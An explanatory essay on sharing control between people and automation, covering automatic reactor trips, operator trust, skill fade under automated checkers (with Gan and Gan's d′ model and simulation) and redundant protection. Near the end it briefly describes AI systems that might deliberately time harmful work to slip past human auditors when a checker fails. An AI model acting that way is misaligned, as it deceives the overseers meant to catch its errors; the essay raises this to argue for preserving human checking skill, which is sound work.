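Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) used a simulated plant to study how people and automation should share fault management under time pressure. Their work and Inagaki's research on take-offs combined mathematical models with experiments. According to Inagaki, both showed that safety required automation at level 6 or above, where the computer does not have to wait for approval. The result is evidence against requiring people to approve every action, although a simulated plant cannot show how often waiting would cause an accident in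 a real one.

One reason for the result may be that people have the least attention to spare when they most need help. Waiting for them to ask for help has a similar weakness. In an experiment Inagaki cites, tired participants were less likely to switch automation on, even when they were supposed to use it.

A person can also respond at once and still miss a necessary step. Near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the pilot of a Boeing 757 pulled up and applied full thrust as soon as the ground warning sounded. The speed brakes, panels that slow the aircraft, were still extended from the descent, and the plane hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that automation should have retracted them, because a pilot would almost never want full thrust and speed brakes together. Retracting them would have supported the pilot's decision to climb, not overruled it.

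The argument against high levels of automation is that automation is sometimes wrong or absent. O'Hara and Higgins describe a study of a fault-management aid with three levels, the highest of which acted unless the person overrode it within 45 seconds. When the aid stopped helping, as it did in 10 per cent of trials, people coped less well if they had been using the middle or highest level than if they had been using the lowest.

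Operators may also lose trust in a system they cannot overrule. *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999) examined automation that took safety actions without allowing people to intervene. Trust held steady when the automation was completely reliable and tended to fall when it was highly but not perfectly reliable. Trust also fell when people disagreed with the automation, even if the automation was right. A trip should therefore display the readings that caused it, so that operators can see why it happened.

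The simplest rule for the reactor is that either the operator or the trip can stop the feed independently. The operator should not need a supervisor's permission or have to prove that the danger is real. At Buncefield, staff worried about a penalty for slowing or stopping a pipeline, and an operator with a similar worry would lose much of the six minutes available. Restarting the feed should be harder than stopping it, and should require someone to find out why it stopped and check how much unreacted material remains.

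This rule works only if stopping is safe. Montana, Jacobs and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor Cooling System* that a shutdown can protect one component while creating a problem for the whole system. On a nuclear submarine, losing a coolant pump can force the reactor to shut down even though the vessel may still need its power. The designer then has to provide an intermediate option, such as running at reduced power, and decide who may choose it.

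### Keeping people able to check

Even with a wide margin, a hold point works only if the person there can recognise a mistake. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) quantify Bainbridge's concern about fading skills. They consider an organisation whose staff use an automated checker to help find errors, and calculate how well the staff would do if it stopped working.

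They measure a person's ability to detect errors with a standard index:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of good items wrongly rejected)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance on the bell curve. Independent sources of evidence add up when d′ is squared, so the skill people need without the checker is

required skill = (d′ needed for the target)² − evidence available without skill or the checker

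In the paper's example, the evidence available without skill or the checker has a value of 0.25. People need a skill of 2.46 to catch half of the errors while wrongly rejecting 5 per cent of good items. They need 8.31, more than three times as much, to catch 90 per cent of the errors at the same rate of wrong rejections.

The organisation also has to allow for the time that retraining takes. If people keep a share q of their skill each period and new training first helps in period L after a failure, they must begin with at least

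required skill ÷ q^(L−1)

Suppose people lose 10 per cent of their skill each period and training takes four periods to help. The first period uses their starting skill, so they lose skill three times before training helps. They therefore need 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.37 times the required skill when the checker fails. To catch half of the errors, they need to start with 3.4 instead of 2.46. Training already under way when the checker fails reduces this amount, but a promise to start training afterwards does not.

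In Gan and Gan's simulation, a better checker can weaken this reserve. The simulated organisation balances the cost of practice and training against the harm from missed errors.

| Checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| More informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

With the better checker, extra human skill prevents few errors in normal work, so the organisation stops routine practice. This is rational because its total expected cost still falls. After ten periods of retraining, the gap between the two organisations during a failure shrinks to about six percentage points. A wide time margin would allow much of this recovery, provided the work can wait and the organisation knows the checker has failed.

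The figures come from a model with assumed costs and rates of forgetting. The evidence from real work fits the model but does not prove it. In a colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of procedures before AI assistance was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the procedures they did without it afterwards. The drop may reflect lost skill, but changes in patients or effort could also have contributed.

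Some regulators already require practice. Gan and Gan note that US reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. US airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within 90 days. Gan and Gan would instead base the minimum on how many errors people must be able to catch.

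An organisation can measure people's skill at finding errors without the checker by testing them on verified work in which it has planted known errors. It needs large samples to track how that skill declines. With 100 faulty and 100 good items, d′ has a standard error of about 0.25, which is precise enough to tell a skill of 2.46 from 8.31 but not to detect the loss from one period to the next.

During a failure, staff can also accept more false alarms. In the simulated organisation with the better checker, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent increased detection from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent. A higher rate suits work that can wait for a second look, such as the finished batch in the reactor.

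The calculation covers only errors defined in advance and checker failures that someone has noticed. It leaves out how long people take to decide and whether they understand the current situation. It also assumes that errors are not deliberately timed for the worst moment. Gan and Gan consider AI systems that might violate this assumption by trying to slip harmful work past human auditors. In their simulation, the organisation with the better checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors on average but 78.5 per cent when the checker first fails, which is when such a system would act.

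Practice may also help people notice failures. O'Hara and Higgins describe a flight-simulation experiment in which participants periodically took over a monitoring task from the automation. Their detection of automation failures improved by about 66 per cent afterwards. The experiment was the only direct test the review found, and the participants were not professional pilots.

### Does protection only move the failure?

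A sceptic may object that a protective device can also fail unnoticed, so adding one only moves the undetected failure somewhere else. This happened at Buncefield, where the high-level switch meant to stop the pipeline had been left disabled.

The failure does move, but an accident then requires two failures at the same time. Suppose the reactor loses cooling once in ten years, always in the worst state. If 27 per cent of operators respond too late, relying on them leads to an accident about once in 38 years. If the company adds a trip that is out of action 1 per cent of the time, and the operators stop watching altogether, an accident would happen about once in 1,000 years. The trip would make matters worse only if it were out of action more than 27 per cent of the time.

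Shared causes can remove much of this benefit. If 5 per cent of cooling failures also disable the trip, the accident happens about once in 170 years. The company should therefore focus on keeping the trip separate, testing it, and confirming after each test that it is ready to work again. The feed valve should also close if it loses power, which turns some hidden failures into needless shutdowns that people will notice.

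The objection applies more strongly to a device that only alerts people. Inagaki reports an experiment with a collision warning for drivers, in which 90 per cent of the alarms were correct. Drivers who relied on the warning braked later than those who kept watching the car ahead, because they checked the situation only after the alarm.

An unreliable alert can also damage trust in equipment that works. Miwa, Terai and colleagues gave people an automated system and a separate alert system that monitored it. When the alert system missed failures, people lost trust in both. A company that adds an alert should therefore repeat its drills with the alert in place, including some where the alert fails to sound.

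### Does ample time breed inattention?

People with hours to spare may also watch less carefully, which would waste the extra time. There is some evidence for this in driving. De Winter and Stanton report that people in a simulated automated car responded quickly to obvious events, such as a pedestrian crossing, but often failed to react to an automation failure when the car was moving slowly. The failure may have been harder to see at low speed, so the result does not show that people relaxed because they had more time.

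Inattention would completely cancel the benefit of extra time only if detection delays grew as fast as the time available. If people had ten times as long but took ten times as long to notice, just as many would be late. The company can test whether this happens by staging both slow and fast failures. It can also use an alarm that compares the scale with the meter, which works whether or not anyone is watching the trend.

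Operators still have to check each batch properly at the final hold point. The company could test whether they do by occasionally changing the displayed weight by 100 kilograms on a batch that a chemist has already approved, while a separate lock keeps the outlet shut. If operators regularly try to release those batches, they are not checking properly, no matter how much time they have.
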